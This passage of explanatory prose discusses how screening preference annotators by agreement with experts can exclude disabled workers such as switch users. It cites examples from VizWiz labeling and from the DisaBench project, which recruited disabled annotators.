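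*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that annotators differ and that there is no correct label to check each preference against. This makes it tempting to screen annotators by their agreement with experts. Suppose applicants must match the experts on eight of ten comparisons, each with a reward difference of one unit. A keyboard user with a β of 5 who shares the experts' preferences will almost always pass. A switch user with a β of 0.5 who shares them just as strongly has a 21% chance of passing. A switch user with the same β who holds the opposite view on every question has a chance below 1%. The developer would then see few noisy labels and little dissent among the accepted annotators.

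The surveys of disabled workers covered online tasks in general, so they can't show how many people fail tests like this. But accessibility research suggests that disabled people are often absent from annotation, even when the data come from them. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) gives the example of VizWiz, a widely used dataset of images from blind people and people with low vision. Sighted workers labeled the images, and their agreement determined which labels counted as accurate.

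Some projects deliberately recruit disabled annotators. *DisaBench* (2026) had four people judge whether 525 answers from language models were harmful to disabled people. Between them, they had experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental health conditions and low vision. Sessions lasted no more than 60 to 90 minutes, and annotators could skip categories they found distressing. The four also had expertise in areas such as AI testing and accessible design, which many people affected by such answers lack.
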